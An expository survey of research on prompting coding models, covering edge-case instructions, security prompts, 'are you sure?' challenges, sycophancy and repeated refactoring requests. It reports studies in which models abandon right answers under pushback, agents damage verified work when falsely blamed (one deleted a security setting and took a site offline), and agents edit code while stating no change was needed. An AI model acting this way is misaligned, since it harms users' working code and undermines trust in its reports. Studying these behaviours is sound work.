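The models had often come close to writing the missing check. A language model writes code one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, ranking the possible next tokens at each step. Li and colleagues examined 250 places where a check was missing and found that "if" ranked in the top three in 69% of them. Their conclusion that the models implicitly recognize the need for a check goes a little far, because "if" is a common way to begin a line of code and its rank doesn't show which condition would have followed. But if the models were that close, a little prompting might be enough to make them write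 the check.

They tried two kinds of push. One was a standing instruction to validate the input, check boundaries and handle runtime errors. The other was a repair method called RobGen, which has two parts. While the model is writing, RobGen raises the score of "if" whenever it ranks second or third, so that it usually comes first. Afterward, if the function's first line still has no check, RobGen inserts the word "if" there and has the model complete the condition. The table shows the average number of conditions per function, for which the human figure was 2.03:

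| Model | No instruction | Robustness instruction | RobGen, both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 1.37 | 1.69 | 3.32 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 1.45 | 1.72 | 3.34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 1.97 | 1.90 | 5.65 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 1.76 | 2.06 | 3.22 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 1.83 | 1.83 | 4.49 |

The instruction added about 0.3 conditions per function for three models and none for the other two. For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, that was enough to match the human total. But the share of human conditions in its code rose only from 43% to 44%, so most of the added checks were not ones a person had thought necessary.

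RobGen reduced the share of functions with a negative index by 20%. For DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, RobGen's first part alone reduced the share from 56.5% to 35.7%. Some of that reduction is automatic, because RobGen forces the model to write more conditions and the index counts conditions.

The table also shows over-defensive code. With RobGen, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B wrote almost three times as many conditions as the human authors, yet its code included only 50% of the human authors' conditions, up from 42%. The extra conditions did not consistently improve test results. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B went from solving 34.4% of tasks to 37.4%, while Qwen2.5-Coder 7B fell from 48.7% to 47.0%.

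### "Defensive programming" in a large app

A standing instruction can do little to improve small functions, since most have only a few ways to fail. In *SWE-Bench Mobile*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole features to build in the iPhone app of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. The app has about 500,000 lines of code. Each of the 50 tasks came with a product description, and most also had a visual design. The best of 22 pairings of agent and model completed 12% of the tasks.

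Tian and colleagues compared twelve prompts using Claude Code with the model GLM 4.6. The baseline was an instruction to read the requirements and implement them. The winning prompt, "Defensive Programming", included the line "Don't just implement the happy path" (the happy path is the case where nothing goes wrong). It also listed things to consider, such as empty data, very long text, slow networks, first-time users and low memory.

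With that prompt, the agent passed 26.7% of the 449 individual tests, compared with 19.3% for the baseline, a difference of about 33 tests. But it completed the same number of tasks, five out of 50, with both prompts. With the second-best prompt, which stressed code quality, the agent passed 26.3% of the tests, about two fewer than with the best one.

Tian and colleagues take the result as evidence that the agent handled edge cases better in features it only partly finished, but their tests can't establish that. The tests search the text of the agent's change for expected patterns and never run the app, so they don't show whether the app works on a slow network. A longer change that handles more situations also has more chances to match a pattern.

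Longer prompts did no better. An eight-step prompt called "Comprehensive", which included "Consider edge cases", passed 22.7% of the tests but completed only two tasks. With so few completed, the difference between two and five may be luck. The results show that the 7.4 points is the margin over the baseline, although the paper's abstract presents it as the advantage of simple prompts over complex ones.

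The most common problem, found in 54% of failures, was a missing feature flag, a switch that lets a company turn on a new feature for some users before others. A list of things that could go wrong would be unlikely to suggest adding one, but engineers at a company that releases its app this way know to do it. A standing instruction could easily have included "put every new feature behind a flag", which would have given the agent information it lacked.

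### Instructions that name the case

In *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation*, Midolo, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) studied which missing details matter by working backward from failures. They gave four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, 1,678 Python tasks and kept those that a model had failed ten times in a row. The model then received the test errors and had up to five rounds to correct its code. If it succeeded, it rewrote the original request so that the request alone would produce working code. The researchers accepted the rewrite if at least one of ten fresh attempts passed.

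A comparison of 627 rewritten requests with the originals showed that the model had added details of the algorithm in 57% and the format of the input or output, including special cases, in 44%. It added examples in 24% and conditions that the result must meet in 23%. In 12%, it specified errors to raise or messages to print. It used more forceful language, such as "must" in place of "should", in only 9%.

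One task asked for a function that converts a number to binary without leading zeros. The rewritten request added that negative numbers get a minus sign and that zero returns "0". Each addition names an edge case and the expected result, like "for an empty list, return null" for the averaging function. Midolo and colleagues therefore advise developers to state which error the code should raise and when, and to avoid phrases such as "handle the error gracefully".

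The advice is sensible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly because it doesn't compare a vague instruction with a precise one on the same task. The percentages show how often each kind of detail appeared in successful rewrites, and a rewrite could contain several kinds. The models also rewrote the requests after seeing the test errors. The researchers discarded rewrites with details that only the tests could have revealed, but a developer may still not think of the remaining details in advance.

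Many developers don't make the effort to write precise requests. Of the 50 practitioners Midolo and colleagues surveyed, 88% found it useful to specify the input and output format, but only 10% said they specify exceptions in more than three quarters of their prompts.

### When saying less seems to help

In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) instead removed one requirement from each task description, such as a limit on the input, a sorting rule or the treatment of an edge case. They ran ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, on the altered tasks.

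On HumanEval, whose 164 problems each give a function's first line and a short description, the models solved 11.8 percentage points fewer tasks on average. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 95.7% to 86.0%. On LiveCodeBench, which uses programming-contest problems, the average drop was 0.9 points. Contest problems repeat the same information in the description, limits, format and worked examples, so a model can often work out what a deleted sentence said from the rest. A developer who includes "an empty list gives null" in both the description and the examples gets the same protection.

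That small average loss is the net of many changes in both directions. Across the ten models, deleting a requirement turned 387 correct LiveCodeBench solutions into failures and 294 failures into correct solutions. In one problem, a traveler must visit every city by the shortest route. The description gave the maximum length of a road and warned about very large numbers. One model used the longest single road in a formula that needed the longest path, and answered 14 instead of 11. Without the limit, it used the right formula. Akli and colleagues argue that the limit had triggered a memorized but unsuitable solution.

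This may be what happened, but the improvements are weak evidence that requirements mislead models. Any change to a request can change the code, and some failures will become successes by luck. The researchers point to 27 tasks on which at least two models improved after a deletion. If each model's improvements had been scattered at random over the 1,055 problems, at least two models would have improved on about 30 tasks. Deletions also did more harm than good for eight of the ten models. A developer has little reason to leave out a requirement that matters, though a long list of irrelevant ones could still make the code worse.

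### Asking for secure code

Security is a hard case for standing instructions, because the dangers are well known and developers can list them in advance. In May 2026, Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of LLM-Generated Code Security Across Prompting Methods*, compared four ways of requesting code for 200 tasks in Python, Java, C and C++:

1. The task description alone.
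2. The same description with a request to write secure code.
3. A five-step procedure that included security requirements and a line-by-line review.
4. The five-step procedure with a list of weaknesses that are common in that type of task, such as those typical of database code.

Five models from 2024, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced 4,000 files with each method. The researchers scanned the files with SonarQube, a program that searches code for known problems without running it. They found no statistically significant reduction in the number of tasks with vulnerabilities or the number of vulnerabilities per line. The prompts did change the mix of weaknesses, so the models were responding to them.

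The fourth method resembles a checklist that a company might give its agents, and even that didn't reliably help. It listed specific weaknesses for a category of task, but not where an attacker could get into the particular program. However, SonarQube can miss flaws and flag harmless code, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't rule out a small benefit.

### Models that already list edge cases

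Much of this evidence comes from models that begin writing code immediately. Reasoning models first work through the problem in text, where they often consider edge cases without being told to. *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (Halim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,150 of these texts, from five open-weight models on CoderEval's 230 Python tasks, and identified 15 kinds of reasoning step, including generating edge cases. How the models used that step varied with the task and with how much the task depended on other code. Drafting unit tests while reasoning was strongly associated with correct code.

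A general reminder to consider edge cases may therefore ask such a model for something it already does. The results for GPT-OSS-20B, which also reasons before it answers, fit this. Without examples, none of the four stricter prompts changed its score significantly in either language.

But reasoning doesn't supply missing facts. The models in the study by Halim and colleagues were given only a function's first line and its description. On one task, Qwen3-14B had to write a function that relied on another function it wasn't shown. It reasoned that the other function "probably" takes a certain type of input and "maybe" processes the items one by one, and continued from those guesses. Telling it to be robust might have led it to add a type check, but it would still have been guessing how the other function worked.

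Instructions can still help a reasoning model if they direct it to information it hasn't used. The proactive prompt in Foresight-SWE did this for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which could search the whole project. Halim and colleagues also tried adding task context or reasoning guidance to their requests, and report that both showed potential to improve the code.

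## Asking "are you sure?"

Asking "are you sure?" without pointing to a problem can lead a model to work through the code again and find a real fault. The model can also take the question as a sign that the developer thinks the code is wrong, and change something to agree. Researchers call this second response sycophancy, which means giving way to the user further than the evidence justifies. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) describes factual sycophancy as giving too much weight to a user's unsupported claim.

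Asking "are you sure?" can lead an assistant to correct a wrong answer or abandon a right one, so an experiment has to count both. The correction rate is the share of wrong first answers that become right after the challenge, and the cave rate is the share of right first answers that become wrong.

### Two discouraging results from 2023

In the FlipFlop experiment, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues tested ten models in 67,640 short conversations (*Are You Sure?*, 2023). In each one, a model chose an answer from a fixed set, on a subject such as science, law or logical fallacies, and a simulated user then challenged the answer whether or not it was right. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

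Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so the changes weren't random. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell 6.4 points because it started at about 88%, with far more right answers to change. The wording also mattered. A plain "Are you sure?" changed 27.3% of answers and lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" changed 57.3% and lowered it by 22.9.

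In the same year, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their own answers, find the problems and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. On common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. The request to find problems implies that there are some, but a more neutral version, which allowed that the answer might be correct, also lowered GPT-4-Turbo's maths score, from 91.5% to 88.0%. (The GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo figures come from samples of 200 questions, so a drop of 3.5 points is seven questions.)

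In two of their examples, the same request had opposite effects. In a problem about party bags, GPT-3.5 had subtracted the absent guests twice, and the review corrected its answer from $18 to $24. In another, it had correctly calculated that a man would spend $75 on yogurt in 30 days, but the review led it to report a mistake that wasn't there.

Huang and colleagues made self-correction work by using the answer key to stop as soon as an answer was right. GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. The model never had to reconsider a right answer, so its cave rate was zero by design. Gupta's experiment had the same advantage, since Gupta sent the "that's wrong" message only after a real failure.

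### Room for a longer reply

FlipFlop limited replies to 200 tokens, and the typical reply to a challenge was 36 words long. That leaves little space for reworking a problem. In November 2026, Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, tested whether the space matters, using a simple protocol:

1. The model received a question with four options, and Lee recorded the letter to which it gave the highest probability.
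2. The simulated user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
3. The model wrote a free reply of at most 96, 256 or 1,024 tokens.
4. Lee recorded its letter again.

This challenge expresses disagreement without giving a reason, much like the wording that did the most damage in FlipFlop. The four models were Alibaba's Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and OLMo-2 7B from the Allen Institute for AI. All are small enough to run, in compressed form, on one laptop graphics card. Lee switched off the Qwen models' separate reasoning mode.

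Qwen3-4B initially answered about 66% of 1,000 exam questions from the MMLU collection correctly. With 96 tokens for its reply, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers but abandoned 8.4% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be chance. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points (95% interval 2.9 to 8.5).

The short limit seems to have stopped the model before it finished checking. Half of Qwen3-4B's replies ran to 396 tokens or more when it had the space, so a limit of 96 cut most of them off. Even in the 1,024-token run, the model abandoned right answers 38.7% of the time when its reply was cut off and 12.4% of the time when it finished. It may have written more on harder questions, which would account for some of that gap. But the short and long runs used the same questions, so difficulty can't explain the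 difference between them.

The tone of a reply was a poor guide to whether the model had changed its answer. OLMo-2 opened about 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", yet with full replies it gave up only 19.7% of its right answers. A developer who sees an apology still has to check whether the code changed.

### The break-even rule

Lee's results follow from some simple arithmetic. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *c* the correction rate and *k* the cave rate. The wrong answers make up a share 1 − *a*, and the challenge repairs a fraction *c* of them, a gain of (1 − *a*)*c*. It destroys a fraction *k* of the right ones, a loss of *ak*. Therefore:

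change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

The change is positive when *c* is greater than *a*(*c* + *k*), which means that the challenge helps only if:

*a* < *c* ÷ (*c* + *k*)

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, *c* is 0.432 and *k* is 0.136, so the break-even accuracy is 0.432 ÷ 0.568, or about 76%. The model first answers 66 of 100 questions correctly. The challenge then corrects about 14.7 of the 34 wrong answers and makes about 9 of the 66 right ones wrong, which gives the gain of 5.7 points. If the model had started with 85 right answers and the rates had stayed the same, the challenge would have corrected 6.5 answers and made 11.6 wrong, a loss of about 5 points.

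Under this rule, the more accurate the model is, the smaller the share of right answers a challenge can spoil and still be worthwhile. At 95% accuracy, a challenge that fixes half of the wrong answers must spoil fewer than about 2.6% of the right ones. However, *a* is the accuracy of the answers the developer actually challenges. A developer who asks only when the code looks suspicious will challenge a higher proportion of wrong answers than one who always asks, and so has more to gain from each challenge.

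Lee's rule is an identity, so anyone who has measured *c* and *k* on a set of questions already knows the change in accuracy on those questions. Lee's claim that the rule predicts the net effect of a challenge is therefore true only in a limited sense. It could predict the effect on other tasks only if the rates carried over, and Lee's own results show that they don't. The table includes questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science dataset. I calculated the break-even column from the two rates.

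| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Correction rate | Cave rate | Break-even accuracy | First accuracy | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MMLU | 96 | 3.3% | 3.9% | 45.8% | 54.0% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 12.3% | 8.4% | 59.4% | 65.8% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 43.2% | 13.6% | 76.1% | 66.0% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 62.6% | 70.2% | −2.6 |
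| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 43.1% | 12.6% | 77.4% | 70.5% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 27.3% | 16.9% | 61.8% | 59.0% | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 33.7% | 19.7% | 63.1% | 59.0% | +2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 21.3% | 3.6% | 85.5% | 85.9% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 49.6% | 3.6% | 93.2% | 85.9% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 36.8% | 12.8% | 74.2% | 76.6% | −1.2 |

Qwen3-4B's first accuracy on ARC was 85.9%, close to the 85% in the worked example, but its accuracy then rose by 3.9 points, whereas the example's fell by 5. It changed only 3.6% of its right answers, about a quarter of its rate on MMLU. A likely reason is that more of its right answers on MMLU were lucky guesses, which it changed more readily. OLMo-2's first accuracy on ARC was above its break-even point and fell slightly, though the drop could be due to chance.

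The ARC rows also show that short replies can't fully explain FlipFlop's results. The ten models in FlipFlop changed 36.8% of their right answers on ARC questions, while Qwen3-4B changed 3.6% even with 96 tokens. Since 2023, models have probably become less likely to change a right answer when questioned.

All of this concerns small models answering multiple-choice questions, with a single wording of the challenge.

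### Larger models

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models, some of them on a task closer to reading code. The model had to follow two counters through several rounds of updates and judge where one of them ended up. When the user mildly disputed its answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than right ones, because it redid the calculation. It showed its working in 15% of replies when nobody challenged it and in 70% to 91% under four of the six politely worded challenges. Most of the replies with working reached the correct answer.

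Claude Haiku 4.5 responded very differently. When the user stated the opposite answer, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In one run it had correctly followed 54 rounds, but after the pushback it said it was recalculating, showed no work, and gave a wrong value. As with Lee's models, the challenge helped when it made the model do the work again.

A developer might therefore want a model that stands its ground, but such a model may also reject valid corrections. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's unsupported answer 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the answer came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%, and half of the suggested answers were correct. Lee found a similar trade-off in Qwen3-4B, in a test that left no room for a reply. Adjusting the model's internal signals eliminated its caving,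 but its correction rate also fell from 13.8% to 1.5%.

### What is known about code

No published experiment appears to have asked a model a bare "are you sure?" about code it had just written and then scored the result with hidden tests. The rates from multiple-choice questions may not apply to code. A model that drops a wrong option has a one-in-three chance of picking the right one by luck, but a random edit almost never repairs a program, so models could correct wrong answers less often in code. They could also spoil right answers less often, because changing a right option always makes the answer wrong, while a rewrite of working code often still works.

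*FeedbackEval* (2025) comes fairly close to testing "are you sure?" One of its conditions is a generic request to repair the code, according to *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026). But *FeedbackEval* gave models only faulty programs, so it can measure whether they fix wrong code, not whether they change correct code when questioned.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best data for the break-even rule. In the study, models reviewed solutions to 116 programming-contest problems without running them. GPT-5.5 solved 83 problems on its first attempt. When it reviewed its own drafts, it fixed 21 of the 33 failures and broke 6 of the 83 successes, for a correction rate of 64%, a cave rate of 7% and a break-even accuracy of about 90%. Its initial accuracy was 72%, so the review helped. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 106, and its review fixed three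 and broke three. The review prompt was an open request that listed possible faults, such as missing edge cases, and included an instruction to return the draft if it was correct. An empty challenge might well do worse.

Scoring can also make a model look as if it had given in when it was right. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, asked six models whether short programs were correct and, if not, to explain and fix them. The models rejected some programs that had passed the benchmark's tests, but closer checking found real defects in 79 programs labeled correct. When the models edited a program that was truly correct, 28.9% of the edits failed the tests or wouldn't run.

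A model's own uncertainty isn't a reliable reason to change code either. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026), models rewrote a solution whenever their measured uncertainty was high. Pass rates on HumanEval fell by 3.2 to 9.7 points because the rewrites tended to replace correct code with incorrect code. Only feedback from running tests reliably helped.

For coding agents, the closest evidence comes from tests that blame the agent for a problem instead of just asking if it is sure. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave agents work already verified as correct, then sent a message falsely blaming that work for a problem. The agents couldn't tell from their files whether the blame was justified. Across 14 models running in Claude Code, the share of runs in which the agent damaged the correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7.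 In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol recognized that no replacement existed for a website's security certificate setting but deleted it anyway, which took the site's secure connection offline. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) reports that agents may also keep editing sound code when a user merely repeats a request.

Mao and colleagues then added a rule that the agent must present new, checkable evidence before it undoes verified work. For two of the models, the share of runs with damage fell from 41.9% to 13.2%. Lee had given Qwen3-4B a vaguer instruction, not to change an answer without a reason, and it made no measurable difference. The stricter rule looks useful, but every accusation in the experiment was false, so it is unclear whether the rule would also make agents ignore a developer who is right.

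### Naming the case instead

Asking "what happens if the list is empty?" takes only a few more words than "are you sure?", and it can also keep the model from changing correct code. If the function correctly returns null for an empty list, the model can confirm this by tracing that one input, which gives it a reason to leave the code alone. "Are you sure?" doesn't specify an input, so the model has to choose which ones to examine, and no single result would settle the question.

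Experiments on code repair support the value of a specific case. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) compared kinds of feedback for small code models, including messages that looked like feedback but had no useful content. The models benefited from being shown specific inputs on which their code had failed. Seeing the faulty code again or criticizing it in words didn't give the same benefit.

But information can also be wrong. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues, 2026) tested five code models on 538 faulty Python programs, some with a person's correct diagnosis and some with a confident but mistaken one. All five models had their highest pass rates with correct diagnoses. The three open-weight models did worse with a mistaken diagnosis than with none, and they mostly followed it even though they could usually identify it as wrong when asked separately.

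A leading question may have a similar effect. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) tested whether models could spot signs of poor design in code. Biased prompts changed up to 72% of the verdicts on unchanged code. A developer who asks "Isn't this broken for empty lists?" reveals which answer they expect. Asking "What does this return for an empty list?" raises the same case without suggesting that anything is wrong, and the developer can check the reply by running the function once.

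## Asking for another round of improvement

When a developer asks "are you sure?", an agent that finds nothing wrong can truthfully say yes and leave the code alone. It can satisfy "improve this" only by changing something, and the developer may then take the change as proof that the old version had a problem. Several research teams have repeated requests for improvement for up to ten rounds and measured the effect on the code.

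### Ten requests to tidy clean code

In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (October 2026), Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues asked coding agents to refactor the same programs ten times in a row. Refactoring means changing the structure of code, for instance by renaming a variable or splitting a long function, without changing what the code does. The task has no natural end, so an agent has to judge when to stop.

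The 60 Java programs were small and already tidy. Fifty were reference solutions to textbook problems such as searching and sorting, each 13 to 229 lines long, and ten were highly graded student projects of roughly 1,400 to 2,100 lines. A language model played the developer. Its instructions allowed it to ask for more refactoring but not to name a target or give a reason. Three GPT models ran in Codex and two Claude models in Claude Code, for 3,000 turns in total.

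The researchers measured churn by counting the lines the agent added, deleted or edited in each turn and dividing the total by the number of lines in the original program. The averaging function has seven lines, so a turn that edits two, deletes one and adds four has a churn of 1. A turn with no changes counted as a stop. They then added up the churn until the first stop, or over all ten turns if the agent never stopped. They expected a sensible agent to decline at once, or to do one cleanup and stop on the second turn.

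The agent left the code unedited in only 454 of the 3,000 turns (15%). The table covers the 50 textbook programs. A keyword search found turns in which the agent declined or said the code was good enough, and the last column gives the share of those turns in which it edited the code anyway.

| Model | Churn before first stop | Edited despite a stop claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.22 | 36.0% |
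| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.41 | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.52 | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20.52 | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.97 | 16.0% |

GPT-5.4 never stopped on these programs, so its figure covers all ten turns, at about three times the original length per turn. The multiples are so large partly because the programs are small: adding 40 lines to a 13-line program gives a churn of about 3. On the student projects, the churn before the first stop was between 0.47 and 0.88.

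The first request was usually worth making. Jiang and colleagues scanned the code with SonarQube after every turn, and most of the improvement in complexity, signs of poor design and estimated repair work came in the first turn. This suggests the programs weren't quite as clean at the start as Jiang and colleagues had assumed. Later turns improved these measures little, while the number of dependencies between classes kept rising. Opus 4.8 added about 42 classes and methods to the average textbook program and deleted about 7. GPT-5.4 deleted 13 that it had added in an earlier turn.

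Stopping didn't last either. Opus 4.8 stopped earliest, on the third turn on average, but started again when the requests continued. Its churn after the first stop was 6.69, the highest of the five models.

On the student projects, Opus 4.8 edited the code in 71.7% of the turns in which it stated that no change was needed. This is the study's most striking figure, but also one of its least reliable. The researchers tuned their keyword search on turns without edits, so their data doesn't distinguish a false match from a real contradiction. Both appear as an edit accompanied by words like "already well-refactored". For example, an agent that finishes a change and adds that nothing more is needed could match without contradicting itself. Across all the turns, 28% of the matches came with an edit. Opus 4.8 also had only 100 turns on the student projects, and it stated that no change was needed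 in only some of them.

The simulated developer was a deliberate worst case. When the researchers replaced it with one that gave concrete directions, in the style of experienced programmers, churn before the first stop went up, unsurprisingly, since the agent had more to do. More reasoning effort didn't make GPT-5.5 stop either. The researchers did not test whether the programs still worked after ten turns.

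None of these requests asked for edge cases, so the experiment can't show whether repeated requests uncover them. A proper refactoring wouldn't even add the missing check to the averaging function, since returning null for an empty list changes what the function does. The experiment does show that a developer learns very little from another edited version about whether the previous one was faulty.

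### An instruction that allows "no"

When agents left the code alone, they usually gave a reason. In 275 of the 454 turns without an edit, the agent asked for a concrete goal, which is sensible when the developer hasn't given one.

Even a single request can push an agent into a needless edit. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 real bug reports for projects in which the maintainers' repair was already in place. The right response was to change nothing except perhaps tests and documentation. Five models made other changes in 35% to 65% of the tasks. With two of the models, the researchers also varied the instruction, and the table gives the share of tasks in which the agent correctly left the code alone:

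| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or leave the code alone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling the agent to reproduce the bug let it discover that there was none, but this didn't help until the instruction also said that making no change was acceptable. A developer who wants another look at the averaging function could write, "Try some unusual inputs, and change the function only if one of them gives a wrong result."

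However, the more permissive instruction also led the agents to leave broken code alone more often. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this on 150 tasks to which they had applied a weaker model's faulty repairs, so the code still needed work. With the bug report alone, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of these tasks, and with the more permissive instruction in 81.3%. For GPT-5.4 mini, the share rose from 77.3% to 93.6%. With either instruction, both models were at least as likely to leave broken code alone as correct code. The faulty repairs came from harder tasks, so this comparison isn't quite fair, but the more permissive instruction seems to have made the agents more reluctant to edit without making them better at judging when to edit.

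On ordinary single tasks, agents don't write much more unnecessary code than people do. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 7,660 runs in which an agent had completed its task and found that about 11% of the units of code in the average change were unnecessary. On SWE-bench Verified, 11 of 18 models left less unnecessary code than the human developers. When asked to audit their own changes afterward, agents found only about a third of the unnecessary code. The heavy rewriting in the refactoring experiment therefore probably came more from the repeated requests than from a general habit of doing too much.

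Repeated requests for real work also change the code's structure. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents repeatedly added features to their own programs. Across the runs, the average number of functions with at least ten separate paths through them grew from 3.6 to 23.7. Some of this growth is legitimate because new features need new branches. But in one program, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a single function from 38 to 240 lines. It copied the same pair of checks for each of seven options instead of writing them once, which created more places where someone can forget an edge case.

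### Ten rounds on secure code

The best-known evidence that repeated improvement does harm concerns security. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) collected ten pieces of C and Java code for sensitive jobs such as checking passwords and querying databases. Scanning tools and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities in the code. The researchers asked GPT-4o to revise each piece ten times with each of four kinds of prompt, producing 400 versions. Each round started from the latest version, with no human corrections in between. After every round, they checked the code with scanning tools and by hand.

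| What the prompts asked for | Vulnerabilities found | Of these, critical |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 29 |
| More speed or less memory use | 124 | 37 |
| Improvement in general | 67 | 14 |
| Better security | 38 | 7 |

Security prompts introduced the fewest vulnerabilities, but still almost four for each sample that had started with none. Across all four kinds of prompt, versions averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the earliest rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven, and 6.2 in the last three.

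One of the samples fetched records from a database safely. It used parameterized queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that nothing a visitor types can run as a command. The prompts asked only for general improvement, along the lines of "make this code better":

1. By the second round, GPT-4o had simplified the way the code built its queries and dropped the parameters.
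2. By the fourth, the code was assembling commands by joining pieces of text, which lets a visitor slip in commands of their own.
3. By the sixth, it stored results for reuse without checking the input properly.
4. By the eighth, it handled groups of changes together in a way that could fail when two users acted at once.
5. By the tenth, it had a whole new layer for database access, with several openings for injected commands.

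Each step looks like something a programmer might do on purpose. The researchers noticed the code seemed more sophisticated after each round, so a developer who only skims it might well trust it more.

Security prompts brought a net improvement in 27% of rounds, mostly in the first three. GPT-4o typically added checks for null and invalid input, the kind of check the averaging function lacks. In later rounds it replaced standard encryption functions with its own versions, or added layers of protection that didn't fit together. Some of the early improvements are puzzling because the samples supposedly had nothing to fix. Either the samples weren't quite clean, or the researchers counted extra precautions as improvements.

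The experiment has no human comparison, and a person who added ten features in a row would also introduce some vulnerabilities, because new features require new code. The paper's main figure, a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, is unclear because the samples began with none and the paper gives no other starting point.

In March 2026, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, reported a similar experiment with 24 programs in Python and Java. Each program came with its own tests and complete defenses against a typical attack. GPT-4o revised each program ten times under four kinds of prompt, which gave 96 chains of revisions. A scanning tool found more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start in 43.7% of the chains. With prompts that asked for stronger security, the share was 28.6%, and with prompts for new features 52.8%. (The rates for the separate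 prompts can't be exact, because each prompt had 24 chains and 28.6% of 24 isn't a whole number.)

The same team then tested three other models, counting only critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. The share of chains that got worse was 10.5% for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. The stricter count explains some of the drop from 43.7%, so these figures don't show how much safer the newer models are.

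Chen and colleagues also describe damage that a scanner can't detect. When a user asked a model to "simplify the code", it deleted a function that validated user input. The scanner reported nothing, because the database queries were still parameterized. When a user asked for better performance, a model replaced specific error handling with an empty block that silently discards every error. Changes like these could remove edge-case handling that a developer got by asking about it in an earlier round.

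To look for such damage, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 review the code for reliability problems, such as unfinished methods and files left open. It found more problems after ten rounds than before in 42.5% of GPT-5-Nano's chains, yet the average number of problems per chain fell slightly. So ten rounds made many programs less reliable and others more reliable, and a developer can't tell in advance which will happen.

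### Three rounds that helped

*Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (Datta, Aljohani and Do, November 2025) reported the opposite result. Five open-weight models, with 8 to 34 billion parameters, wrote programs for 1,404 tasks in eight languages. A detector searched each program for known insecure patterns. The model then received the original task, its earlier attempts, the kinds of weakness the detector had flagged and a short hint about each. The prompt asked it to remove those weaknesses with small, targeted changes. This loop ran three times.

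The average share of secure programs rose from 70.7% to 79.4% over three rounds. The first round added 6.0 percentage points, the second 1.7 and the third 1.0. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B gained the most, 11.6 points in total, and OpenCoder 8B the least, 4.2 points. Revisions rarely made a secure program insecure. This happened to less than 1% of Qwen's programs in the first round, rising to between 1% and 2% by the third.

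### Why the studies disagree

Shukla and colleagues began with code that had no known vulnerabilities, so the number of vulnerabilities could only go up. Datta and colleagues began with a set of programs, about 29% of them insecure, so the models had plenty to repair. The break-even rule for "are you sure?" also applies to revisions.

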